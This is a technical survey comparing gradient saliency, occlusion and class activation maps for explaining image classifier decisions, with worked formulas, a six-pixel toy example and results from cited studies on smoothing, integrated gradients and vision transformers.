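# Comparing gradient saliency, occlusion and early-layer class activation maps for locating the evidence behind an image classifier's decision

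## What an attribution map shows and what it leaves open

An attribution map is a grid of numbers laid over an image, with each number showing how much the area under it mattered to one output of an image classifier. Researchers also call it a saliency map, sensitivity map or heatmap, and usually display it as a colour overlay. People use these maps to find out why a classifier gave its answer, such as whether an X-ray model responded to the lung or to something printed beside it.

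Three common methods for making an attribution map are gradient saliency, occlusion and class activation mapping. Gradient saliency measures how quickly the class score changes with each pixel. Occlusion covers part of the image and records the change in score. Class activation mapping adds up the responses of features inside the network. Because these methods measure different things, their maps of the same image can differ even when each is computed correctly.

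### From photograph to class score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe the usual design in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters across the output of the previous layer and sets negative responses to zero. Each filter produces its own grid of responses, or activations, called a feature map. Many layers then shrink the map by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, a step known as pooling. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces, and the fifth to whole objects.

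The grids get coarser in later layers. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 56 by 56 cells as typical of an early layer and 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 as typical of the last. Each cell corresponds to a square 4 pixels wide in the 56 by 56 grid and 32 pixels wide in the 7 by 7 grid. Software enlarges either grid to fit the image, which makes the picture smoother but adds no information.

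Each cell depends on a wider window of the input, called its receptive field. *Size Matters* (2021) defines this as the area containing all the pixels that can influence one position of a feature map. Working back from one cell towards the image gives its width. If a layer has filters k cells wide and moves them s cells at a time (its stride), then r neighbouring cells of its output draw on s × r + (k − s) cells of its input, a rule that *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) takes from Araujo and colleagues. Zeiler and Fergus's first layer uses filters 7 pixels wide at stride 2, then pools over 3 cells at stride 2. One pooled cell covers 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 cells before pooling, and those cover 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 pixels. Neighbouring pooled cells are only 4 pixels apart, so their windows overlap heavily, and the evidence behind a bright cell may lie outside its own small square. *Understanding the Effective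 Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence within the window falls away from the centre like a bell curve, leaving an effective field that fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

The final layer gives every class a number, its class score or logit, which can be of any size and sign. A function named softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

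p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

Here z_c is the logit of class c and p_c is its probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Two classes with logits 5 and 3 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two classes with logits 105 and 103.

Software resizes and crops a photograph before the classifier receives it. Zeiler and Fergus shrank each image until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, cut out the central square, subtracted the average training image and gave the network crops of 224 by 224 pixels. If a photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels goes through those steps and the central crop is used, each pixel that reaches the network represents nearly 12 by 12 pixels of the original. Cropping also removes a strip almost 690 pixels wide from both the left and the right, so a date stamp in either strip cannot have influenced the decision.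 The attribution map corresponds to the resized and cropped image, and stretching it over the full photograph can move its bright spots into areas the network never received.

### Three meanings of "the evidence"

Suppose the classifier answers "car" and somebody wants to know what the evidence was. The request has at least three readings.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed gradient saliency by approximating the class score near a given image with a linear function that has one weight per pixel. They took the size of each weight as that pixel's importance, so the top pixels are those where a tiny change would affect the score most. The method doesn't remove any part of the image, and its result holds only for images almost identical to the original.

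Occlusion tests how a classifier's output changes when part of the image is hidden. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

The gradient and the effect of removing an input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, even in a linear function. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments worth 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2 after ten years, with $100,000 put into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar in the second would return almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, so the gradient ranks the second higher.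 But removing the first investment would take away $105,000 of the final $115,000, while removing the second would take away $10,000. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and the removal effects are useful for explaining the total. Ancona and colleagues think that explanations of classifiers usually call for removal effects.

Their example is also the easiest case, because the formula is linear and multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives the removal effect exactly. This conversion does not hold in general for a network whose response is nonlinear and can saturate. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) similarly warns that high local sensitivity in its own analysis does not identify the causally relevant content of an image.

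The remaining reading concerns which active features feed the class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the class activation map, or CAM, for networks that end by averaging each feature map down to one number and taking a weighted sum of those averages as the class score. Averaging and weighting can change places, so one can apply the class's weights cell by cell instead:

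CAM(cell) = w_1 × A_1(cell) + w_2 × A_2(cell) + …

where A_1, A_2 and so on are the feature maps and w_1, w_2 their weights for the class. The average of this map over all its cells equals the class score, apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, accordingly describe such a map as an exact rearrangement of the score, and so no independent evidence about the decision. The identity depends on that particular ending and does not carry over to layers further back. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, adds a point about reading Grad-CAM, a popular variant that derives the weights from gradients. It assigns importance to internal features, each of which summarises a region, and this is why its maps look fuzzy.

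How strongly a feature map responds doesn't reliably show how much it influences the classifier's output. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The weights in a CAM are meant to discount features like the lettering.

### When a correct map looks wrong

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model uses, regardless of what a person expects it to use. A faithful map may look absurd because classifiers learn shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) recounts how a pneumonia classifier relied on watermarks identifying the hospital. The watermarks were informative because hospitals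 differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reproduces radiographs with hospital tokens like those that earlier studies had found classifiers using.

Shortcuts can also lie inside the body. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the drain shows up in X-rays of patients already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a measurement by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on a network that detects collapsed lungs. The network's AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them (1 means a perfect ranking of sick above healthy, and 0.5 is chance).

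Domeniconi and colleagues describe how a person can misjudge a faithful map. If every X-ray with a tumour in the training set has a small cross at the bottom, the model will learn the cross. A faithful map will then highlight the cross, and the viewer will call it a bad map. A benchmark that scores maps against hand-drawn boxes around the object has the same problem. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that answers "car" partly because of the road, so a map that correctly marks the road loses points.

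The opposite error is to trust a decision because its map looks sensible. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions by each of two chest X-ray classifiers at hospitals in the United States and Vietnam, and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network at the training hospital, this concentration separated correct from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.484, no better than chance, while the model's own confidence reached 0.646. The map was clearly informative only in Vietnam (0.618), where confidence still did better (0.685). The result concerns whether a plausible map indicates a correct decision. It leaves open whether the map shows what the model relied on, since a model can misread the very patch of lung it used. Ordinary photographs have no ground truth for what the model relied on, which the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls the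 big issue with all of these methods.

### Settings that change the map

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to five mathematical choices that users rarely see. Some simpler settings arise with every method, and a reader needs to know them before interpreting the map's colours.

Take the output to be explained. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit, on the ground that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, mostly favour the probability. If brightening a pixel raises every logit equally, no probability moves, and yet the logit gradient marks that pixel as important. Their worry about probabilities is saturation, which a little algebra makes plain:

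gradient of p_c = p_c × (1 − p_c) × (gradient of z_c − weighted average of the other classes' gradients)

In the gradient of the class probability, each rival class is weighted by its share of the remaining probability. The whole gradient is also multiplied by a factor that is 0.25 when the class probability is 0.5 and below 0.001 when it is 0.999. This factor is the same for every pixel, so it dims the whole map without changing the pattern, until the values are too small to distinguish from rounding error. Occlusion has a similar problem. If the one rival class has a logit of 3, a fall in the target class's logit from 12 to 10 lowers its probability only from 0.9999 to 0.9991.

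The bracket in that formula is a difference between classes, so using the gradient of the probability means contrasting one class with its rivals. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated earlier experiments on this contrast. They changed the pixels of test images by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the gradient. Following the plain logit gradient raised the logit, while following the contrastive gradient raised the probability and the accuracy.

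They then tested bird photographs for which the classifier gave more than one species a substantial probability. Ordinary maps for the top two species looked much alike, whereas contrastive maps were nearly complementary. The runner-up had, on average, 0.288 of the two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the areas that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the runner-up raised its share to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the contrastive one. Contrastive maps are clearly better for telling two close candidates apart. The choice between explaining the probability and explaining the logit may matter less when comparing methods, provided that all of them use the same one. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which averages gradients along a path of images, switching from probability to logit lowered the benchmark score in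 all nine settings but left the ranking of methods unchanged.

The signs of attribution values can also be misread. *A matter of attitude* (2023) explains that a positive gradient means raising the pixel's value would raise the score, and a negative gradient means lowering it would. A negative gradient therefore doesn't show evidence against the class. A car's black tyre, for example, would be expected to have negative gradients, because darker pixels there raise the score for "car". In an occlusion map, however, a negative value does mean that the score rose when the patch covered that place. Many authors plot absolute values, but Ancona and colleagues object that this hides evidence against the class. Even so, in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), all three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on every dataset.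 In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) compared leaving negative values unchanged, setting them to zero and taking absolute values. They found that the best choice depended on the method, with unchanged values best for Grad-CAM and absolute values best for integrated gradients.

A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, but the map shows only one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. *There and Back Again* (2020) discusses the sum and the norm (the length of the vector) as alternatives. For gradients of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the largest absolute value is 0.5, the norm is 0.71 and the sum is zero, so the sum hides a pixel that affects the classifier's output. Inside the network, hundreds of channels have to be combined in the same way. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based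 Saliency Methods* (2020) found that dropping their gradients' signs before adding can produce maps that trace the objects in the picture but are unrelated to the class in question.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for judging a map without human-drawn boxes. For the deletion score, one removes pixels in the map's order of importance, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the map ranks the pixels the model relies on highest, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, one restores pixels in the same order to an emptied image, and a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues filled deleted pixels with a constant value but began insertion from a heavily blurred copy, because the outline of a filled region can itself sway the classifier. Both scores remain standard,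 and *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports them with black, mean-coloured and blurred fills.

### A six-pixel example

A classifier small enough to work by hand supplies the answer key that photographs lack. Its image is a row of six grey pixels, x1 to x6, each between 0 (black, standing for "removed") and 1 (white). It has one class, whose score is

f = min(1, x1 + x2) + x5 × x6

All six pixels equal 1 in the image to be explained. The first term is min(1, 2) = 1, the second is 1 × 1 = 1, and the score is 2.

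Pixels 1 and 2 are redundant evidence, since either one alone earns the full first point, which is lost only when both are removed. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a similar pair, two inputs at 1 whose sum has passed its ceiling. The second point requires both pixels 5 and 6, and either one alone earns nothing. Pixels 3 and 4 do not appear in the formula, so their values have no effect.

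Schwenke and Atzmueller built datasets from these roles, using OR gates for redundant inputs, AND gates for complementary ones, and irrelevant inputs as a baseline that no relevant input should score below. They also distinguish two standards for a complete answer. One requires a smallest set of pixels that secures the score of 2, either {1, 5, 6} or {2, 5, 6}, and the other requires every pixel that carries relevant information, {1, 2, 5, 6}. A map that leaves out only one of the redundant pixels, 1 or 2, still meets the first standard, but a map that leaves out both meets neither, because half of the score came from that pair.

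Because an attribution map has only one number per pixel, even a map that marks all four pixels cannot show whether the classifier needs both pixels in a pair or just either one. Ancona and colleagues make the general point that a single number per input is too little to capture interactions between inputs.

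## Computing and reading a gradient saliency map

Gradient saliency needs the least computation of the three methods. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and gives every pixel its own number.

### The procedure

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the method in December 2013. Write S_c(I) for the logit of class c on an image I, and I_0 for the particular image under study. The gradient w and the map M are

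w = ∂S_c / ∂I, evaluated at I = I_0

M(i, j) = max( |w(i, j, red)|, |w(i, j, green)|, |w(i, j, blue)| )

where i and j are a pixel's row and column. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, w contains 150,528 numbers and M contains 50,176. Computing them takes three steps.

1. Run the image forwards through the network, keep the activations of every layer, and pick the logit of the class in question.
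2. Set the gradient to 1 at that logit and to 0 at all the others, then work backwards layer by layer with the chain rule until reaching the pixels.
3. Take the largest absolute value over the three colour channels at each pixel, and lay the results out as a grid.

Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed.

Each kind of layer has its own rule for passing gradients backward, and these rules explain much of what a gradient map looks like. In a convolution, a cell receives the gradient of every output it fed into, multiplied by the connecting weight. A ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero, passes the gradient on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which four cells have inputs of 1, 0, −1 and −10 and incoming gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and only the 0.4 gets through.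 Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the cell with the largest response in the pooling window. A variant called guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients at each ReLU. Its maps look cleaner, but they are no longer gradients of the class score.

A gradient of 0.5 means that raising the input value by 0.01 would raise the logit by about 0.005. The units depend on preprocessing. Many networks receive colour values that have been divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225, which makes the gradient with respect to the original pixel values about 4.4 times as large as the gradient with respect to the network's input. This factor is nearly the same for every pixel, so it hardly affects the map's appearance, but it matters when comparing numbers from two programs. Display software also usually rescales each map to its own maximum, so one extreme pixel can darken all the rest,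 and equal brightness in two maps does not mean equal gradients.

The method's main advantage is speed. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) reports that computing gradient maps of 100 photographs for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, took 0.78 seconds on one graphics card. Occlusion maps for the same number of photographs took 368 seconds. The gradient method also requires no patch size, stride or fill value, and it doesn't involve running the network on pictures with grey squares in them. However, it requires access to the network's weights, whereas occlusion requires only the outputs.

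### Saturation in the six-pixel example

The six-pixel classifier has the score f = min(1, x1 + x2) + x5 × x6, and every pixel equals 1. Pixels 1 and 2 add up to 2, well past the ceiling of 1, so a tiny change to either leaves the first term at 1 and their gradients are zero. The slope of x5 × x6 with respect to x5 is x6, which is 1, and the slope with respect to x6 is likewise 1. Pixels 3 and 4 have no effect. Hence

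gradient = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

The redundant pair contributes half of the score but gets the same saliency value as the two pixels that contribute nothing. The calculation is correct, because a tiny change to pixel 1 or 2 would not affect the score. This effect is called saturation. Sarpong and Commey state that, in general, a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat.

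Large networks have many such flat places. A ReLU with a clearly negative input stays off under any tiny change, even if a larger change would switch it on. Max-pooling produces redundancy similar to that of pixels 1 and 2. If two neighbouring cells have almost equal activations, the weaker one gets no gradient, although its value would become the pooled output if the stronger one were removed.

The gradient can also mislead about pixels that it does mark. It approximates f by the linear function 2 + (x5 − 1) + (x6 − 1), which correctly predicts that removing pixel 5 lowers the score from 2 to 1. The function predicts a score of 0 when both pixels 5 and 6 are removed, but the true score is 1, because removing the first of them already loses the point that depends on both. It predicts no change when pixels 1 and 2 are removed, but the true score also falls to 1. A dark area on a gradient map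 may therefore be irrelevant to the class, or it may contain evidence where small changes in pixel values don't affect the score, and the map does not distinguish these cases.

### Why the maps look noisy

A plain gradient map for a photograph usually looks like scattered bright dots that only loosely follow the objects. Part of this pattern comes from the network's architecture and would appear whatever the photograph showed.

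Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) apply a 2 by 2 filter, with weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row, to a 16 by 16 image in which every pixel is 1. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so its 64 positions don't overlap, and the score is the sum of all 64 outputs. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, and its gradient equals that weight. The gradient is therefore −1 at the bottom right of every 2 by 2 block and 1 everywhere else, a regular pattern that Herdt and colleagues call checkerboard noise. Because the calculation is linear, the gradient doesn't depend on the pixel values, and a picture of a dog would give the same pattern. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would have the same gradient, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, because each would be multiplied by all four weights.

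Taking absolute values would hide this checkerboard, but only because all four weights have the same magnitude. A 3 by 3 filter at stride 2 leaves a pattern even if all nine weights are 1, because each pixel's gradient then equals the number of filter positions that cover it, which is 4, 2 or 1.

In a real network, the gradient arriving from later layers does depend on the image, and it is multiplied by patterns like these. Going from 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells takes five halvings, and each can add a pattern at its own scale. Where a network halves its grid by max-pooling over 2 by 2 blocks, three of every four cells receive no gradient, which scatters the map further.

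Muzellec and colleagues measured this in full-sized networks by splitting gradient maps into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform. Low frequencies represent broad patches, and high frequencies represent changes from one pixel to the next. In ResNet-50, the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights showed similar jumps, so learning cannot have caused them. Average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over a block, reduced the jumps. In VGG16, an older network, max-pooling added less high-frequency content at stride 1 than at stride 2, and increasing the stride to 4 made little further difference.

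Noise can also come from pixel values instead of pixel positions. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, treat the score as a function of each pixel's value and split that function into waves. They prove that taking the gradient amplifies fast waves (a high-pass filter), and that averaging over randomly perturbed inputs suppresses them (a low-pass filter).

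A single wave a × sin(ωx) has slope aω × cos(ωx), so its contribution to the gradient grows in proportion to its frequency ω. Averaging over Gaussian noise added to x, with standard deviation σ, multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which shrinks high-frequency waves the most.

Suppose pixel A affects the score through a ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000 × x_A), and pixel B through a gentle curve, sin(x_B). Changing pixel A can't move the score by more than 0.02, while taking pixel B from black to white moves it by 0.84. Yet the gradient for A reaches 10 and the gradient for B never exceeds 1, so a plain gradient map will usually rank A far above B. Averaging the gradients over noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 multiplies A's gradient by exp(−50), which is practically zero, and leaves B's almost unchanged.

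Taking the gradient and averaging together keep a middle band of frequencies, and the noise level determines which band. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that maps made by averaging squared gradients can contradict each other even when only the noise level changes, much as the order of A and B reverses here. They propose choosing the level that best matches the classifier's own frequencies, or combining maps from many levels. Their frequencies describe how the score varies with a pixel's brightness, whereas Muzellec and colleagues measured spatial frequencies across the map.

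### Averaging, multiplying and integrating

Researchers have proposed many repairs, and each comes with settings of its own. SmoothGrad, which takes its name from *SmoothGrad* (2017), computes the gradient on many noisy copies of the image and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(I) = (1/N) × [ gradient at (I + noise_1) + … + gradient at (I + noise_N) ]

The user has to choose how much noise to add and how many noisy copies of the image to use. *Saliency Maps* gives the usual advice as noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey point out that if the gradients keep their signs, their average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, which scores an image by averaging the original model's scores over noisy copies of it. More noise makes the map steadier, but the smoothed model it describes then differs more from the original.

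Noise also pushes very bright and very dark pixels outside the range of valid values. A white pixel leaves that range in about half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62 per cent of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to copies with out-of-range pixels.

SmoothGrad's averaging makes maps more stable, including on recent networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks and 1,000 photographs, measuring how much each map changed when the image was changed slightly. This measure is called max-sensitivity, and lower scores mean more stable maps. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.770 and SmoothGrad 0.242. Across the eight networks, the plain gradient's score was 1.9 to 3.9 times SmoothGrad's.

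Averaging over noisy copies does little to correct saturation in the six-pixel example. Pixels 1 and 2 have a nonzero gradient only in copies where the noise brings their sum below 1. With noise of 0.2 per pixel, this happens about twice in 10,000 copies, so a run of 50 has roughly a 1 per cent chance of containing at least one.

VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, so it highlights pixels whose gradient is unstable. In tests by Muzellec and colleagues on ResNet-50, its faithfulness score (insertion minus deletion) was 0.36, against 0.23 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for the plain gradient. But in tests by Nishankar and colleagues, its max-sensitivity averaged 16.4 on one transformer and 73.5 on another, with a few extreme images pulling the averages up.

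Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of the change in output from setting the input to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function, such as the one in the investment example. The result depends on what colour zero represents. Preprocessing commonly subtracts the average training image, which makes zero a mid-range colour, and a pixel of exactly that colour gets no attribution, whatever its role in the classifier's decision.

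Multiplying the gradient by the input also copies the outlines of the photograph into the map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, describe the input as a smoothing filter that is independent of the model, which is a reason to distrust the map's tidy appearance. By Nishankar and colleagues' measure, gradient times input was also more sensitive to small changes than the plain gradient on all eight networks.

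Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with saturation directly. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the real image x, averaging the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i over the line from x′ to x

The attributions add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. Suppose all six pixels start at black and brighten together. The slope for pixels 1 and 2 is 1 until both reach 0.5, when their sum reaches its maximum of 1, and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. The slope for pixel 5 equals the current value of pixel 6, and vice versa. Both values rise from 0 to 1, so these slopes also average 0.5. All four relevant pixels therefore get 0.5, and the total is 2, which equals the difference in score.

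This success depends on the baseline. From a mid-grey image with every pixel at 0.5, the sum of pixels 1 and 2 starts at the ceiling and never drops below it, so both pixels again get zero attribution. From a white baseline, every attribution is zero because the baseline and the image are the same. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the choice of baseline an open research question. It also cites a finding that with 20 to 300 steps along the line, the sum over those steps comes within 5 per cent of the exact integral.

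Satisfying completeness doesn't show that a map credits the right pixels. In this example, gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which also adds up to the full score of 2 but assigns nothing to pixels 1 and 2. Integrated gradients also doesn't eliminate noise. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, it was more sensitive to small changes than the plain gradient on six of the eight networks.

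DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, handles flat regions in a related way. It compares each neuron's activation on the input image with its activation on a reference image, and this difference can be large even where the gradient is zero. The user again has to choose the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to compute a good one from data.

### Blurring and filtering

Another approach is to smooth the noisy gradient across the image. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), a recent example, changes the image in 500 small steps along its gradient, takes the absolute difference from the original as the map, and blurs the map with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 7.7 pixels. The blur spreads a single bright pixel into a spot about 18 pixels wide at half its peak brightness, so the map loses most of the fine resolution that distinguishes gradients from coarser methods.

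The table shows how each repair changes the six-pixel example. The last row is a moving average over three neighbouring pixels, with zeros beyond the edges.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
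| Integrated gradients from black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Blurred gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Blurring ranks pixel 4, which has no effect on the score, above pixels 1 and 2, which earn half of it.

Muzellec and colleagues designed a more selective filter, FORGrad, which removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method by trying many values on 1,280 photographs and keeping the one that gave the highest faithfulness. On 1,280 other photographs, filtering raised the faithfulness of plain gradients for ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.28, and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. VarGrad did not benefit (0.36 before and 0.35 after).

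Some of this gain is to be expected, because Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on the same kind of score that they then reported. Their control experiments make the gain more convincing. Random maps made of broad blobs scored −0.018 for faithfulness, so smoothness alone does not raise the score. The filtered maps also changed less under noise, which the tuning did not target. However, another measure, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the classifier's score with the pixels' attributions, did not improve. It was 0.40 before filtering and 0.39 after. They think this measure favours fine-grained maps, since random scattered dots scored 0.31 on it and random blobs 0.14.

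Smoothing the gradients before building the saliency map can give a different result from smoothing the finished map. In the stride-2 example, averaging the signed gradients over a block gives 0.5, while taking absolute values first gives 1. For SmoothGrad on ResNet-50, filtering the gradients before building the map gave a faithfulness of 0.37, compared with 0.32 for filtering the finished map. The order made no difference for the plain gradient.

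Herdt and colleagues worked with gradients at hidden layers and tried to remove the checkerboard at its source. At each strided convolution after the first, they replaced the backward gradient with the average of four copies, shifted by zero or one pixel along each axis. In their small example, this would give every pixel a gradient of 0.5. They also trained smoother replacements for the strided layers, which gave ResNet-50 an accuracy of 76.05 per cent, compared with 76.15 for the original.

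The cleaned maps scored better on insertion but worse on deletion. With DeepLIFT on three ImageNet networks, averaging the four copies raised the insertion score by 0.84 per cent but made the deletion score 16.2 per cent worse. The trained replacements raised insertion by 2.14 per cent and made deletion 11.8 per cent worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the striding may make the original network really depend on some pixels more than on others.

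If they are right, part of the checkerboard accurately describes the network, and removing it makes the map easier to read but less accurate about individual pixels. Muzellec and colleagues regard the high frequencies as uninformative because a filtered gradient predicted the effect of small image changes almost as well as the original did. Both views could be right if the fine pattern matters when single pixels change but largely cancels out over wider areas. Filtering would then do little harm for a user who wants to know which region mattered, but the raw gradient would be better for examining a single pixel.

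### Gradients of vision transformers

Much of this research concerns convolutional networks, but many current classifiers are vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, converts each into a list of numbers called a token, and mixes information between tokens through attention. For patches of that size, the cutting and conversion are equivalent to a convolution with 16-pixel filters at stride 16. The stride-2 derivation therefore also applies here, with a coarser grid, because each filter multiplies a pixel by only one weight, determined by the pixel's position in the patch. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared input-gradient maps of two ResNets and the transformer ViT-B/16, and found a visible patch structure in the transformer's maps.

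Filtering helps much less on a vision transformer. Muzellec and colleagues raised the faithfulness of plain gradients there only from 0.09 to 0.10, which they attribute to smoother gradients and the absence of pooling and striding. The patch step does use striding, though, and its grid is hard to filter out. The grid repeats only 14 times across a 224-pixel image, so a filter that keeps moderately broad shapes also keeps the grid.

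Plain gradients are also less stable on several transformers. Nishankar and colleagues measured a max-sensitivity of 2.692 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.770 on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad reduced the ViT-B/16 figure to 0.699, making its smoothed maps about as stable as ResNet-50's unsmoothed ones. The six other networks, all transformers or hybrids, ranged from 0.787 to 1.240 for plain gradients. The networks also differ in size, so transformer design may not explain the whole gap.

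In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) developed a fix specifically for transformers. They write each layer as L(X) applied to X, plus a constant, where L(X) is a set of weights that depends on the input X. By the product rule, the layer's gradient has two parts, one from the weights themselves and one from how the weights change with the input. They attribute much of the instability to the second part and drop it.

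For example, x² can be treated as an input x multiplied by a weight that also equals x. At x = 3 the gradient is 6, of which 3 comes from the weight itself and 3 from the weight changing with the input. Multiplying the input by the weight alone gives 9, which is the output, while multiplying it by the full gradient gives 18.

DAVE then averages the remaining part over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, which suppresses patterns tied to the patch grid, and multiplies the result by the input. Wróbel and colleagues tested the method on two transformers by removing input pixels, starting with those ranked least important. The class probability fell less with DAVE's ranking than with those of the other methods they tried. The user has to choose a range of rotations (Wróbel and colleagues allow up to 20 degrees either way), the shifts, a noise level and a number of copies.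 Because DAVE drops part of the gradient, its map no longer measures how the score responds to a tiny change in a pixel.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training can also produce cleaner gradients. It trains a network on images with small alterations chosen to cause errors, so that the network learns to ignore those alterations. Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, on 1,735 photographs that all four classified correctly. The unsmoothed gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks showed the outlines of objects.

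They then added random noise to each photograph, mild enough to leave it recognisable, and compared the gradient maps before and after using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels. The correlation was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks must have averaged below about 0.03, meaning their pixel rankings before and after the noise were almost unrelated.

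The stability comes with lower accuracy. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained GoogLeNet reached 50.94 per cent, against 68.86 for the ordinary version, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 56.25 per cent, against 75.59. This approach can help someone who is still choosing a network, but not someone trying to explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made, because the adversarially trained version is a different classifier and may rely on different evidence.

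Bansal and colleagues used the same networks to test how smoothing affects comparisons between models. They used SSIM, a score for the structural similarity of two images, to compare maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained one. As they increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad towards 800, the similarity rose to about 1.4 times its original level. Guided backpropagation raised it from 0.239 to 0.377. They warn that smoothing can therefore make two quite different classifiers appear to rely on the same evidence.

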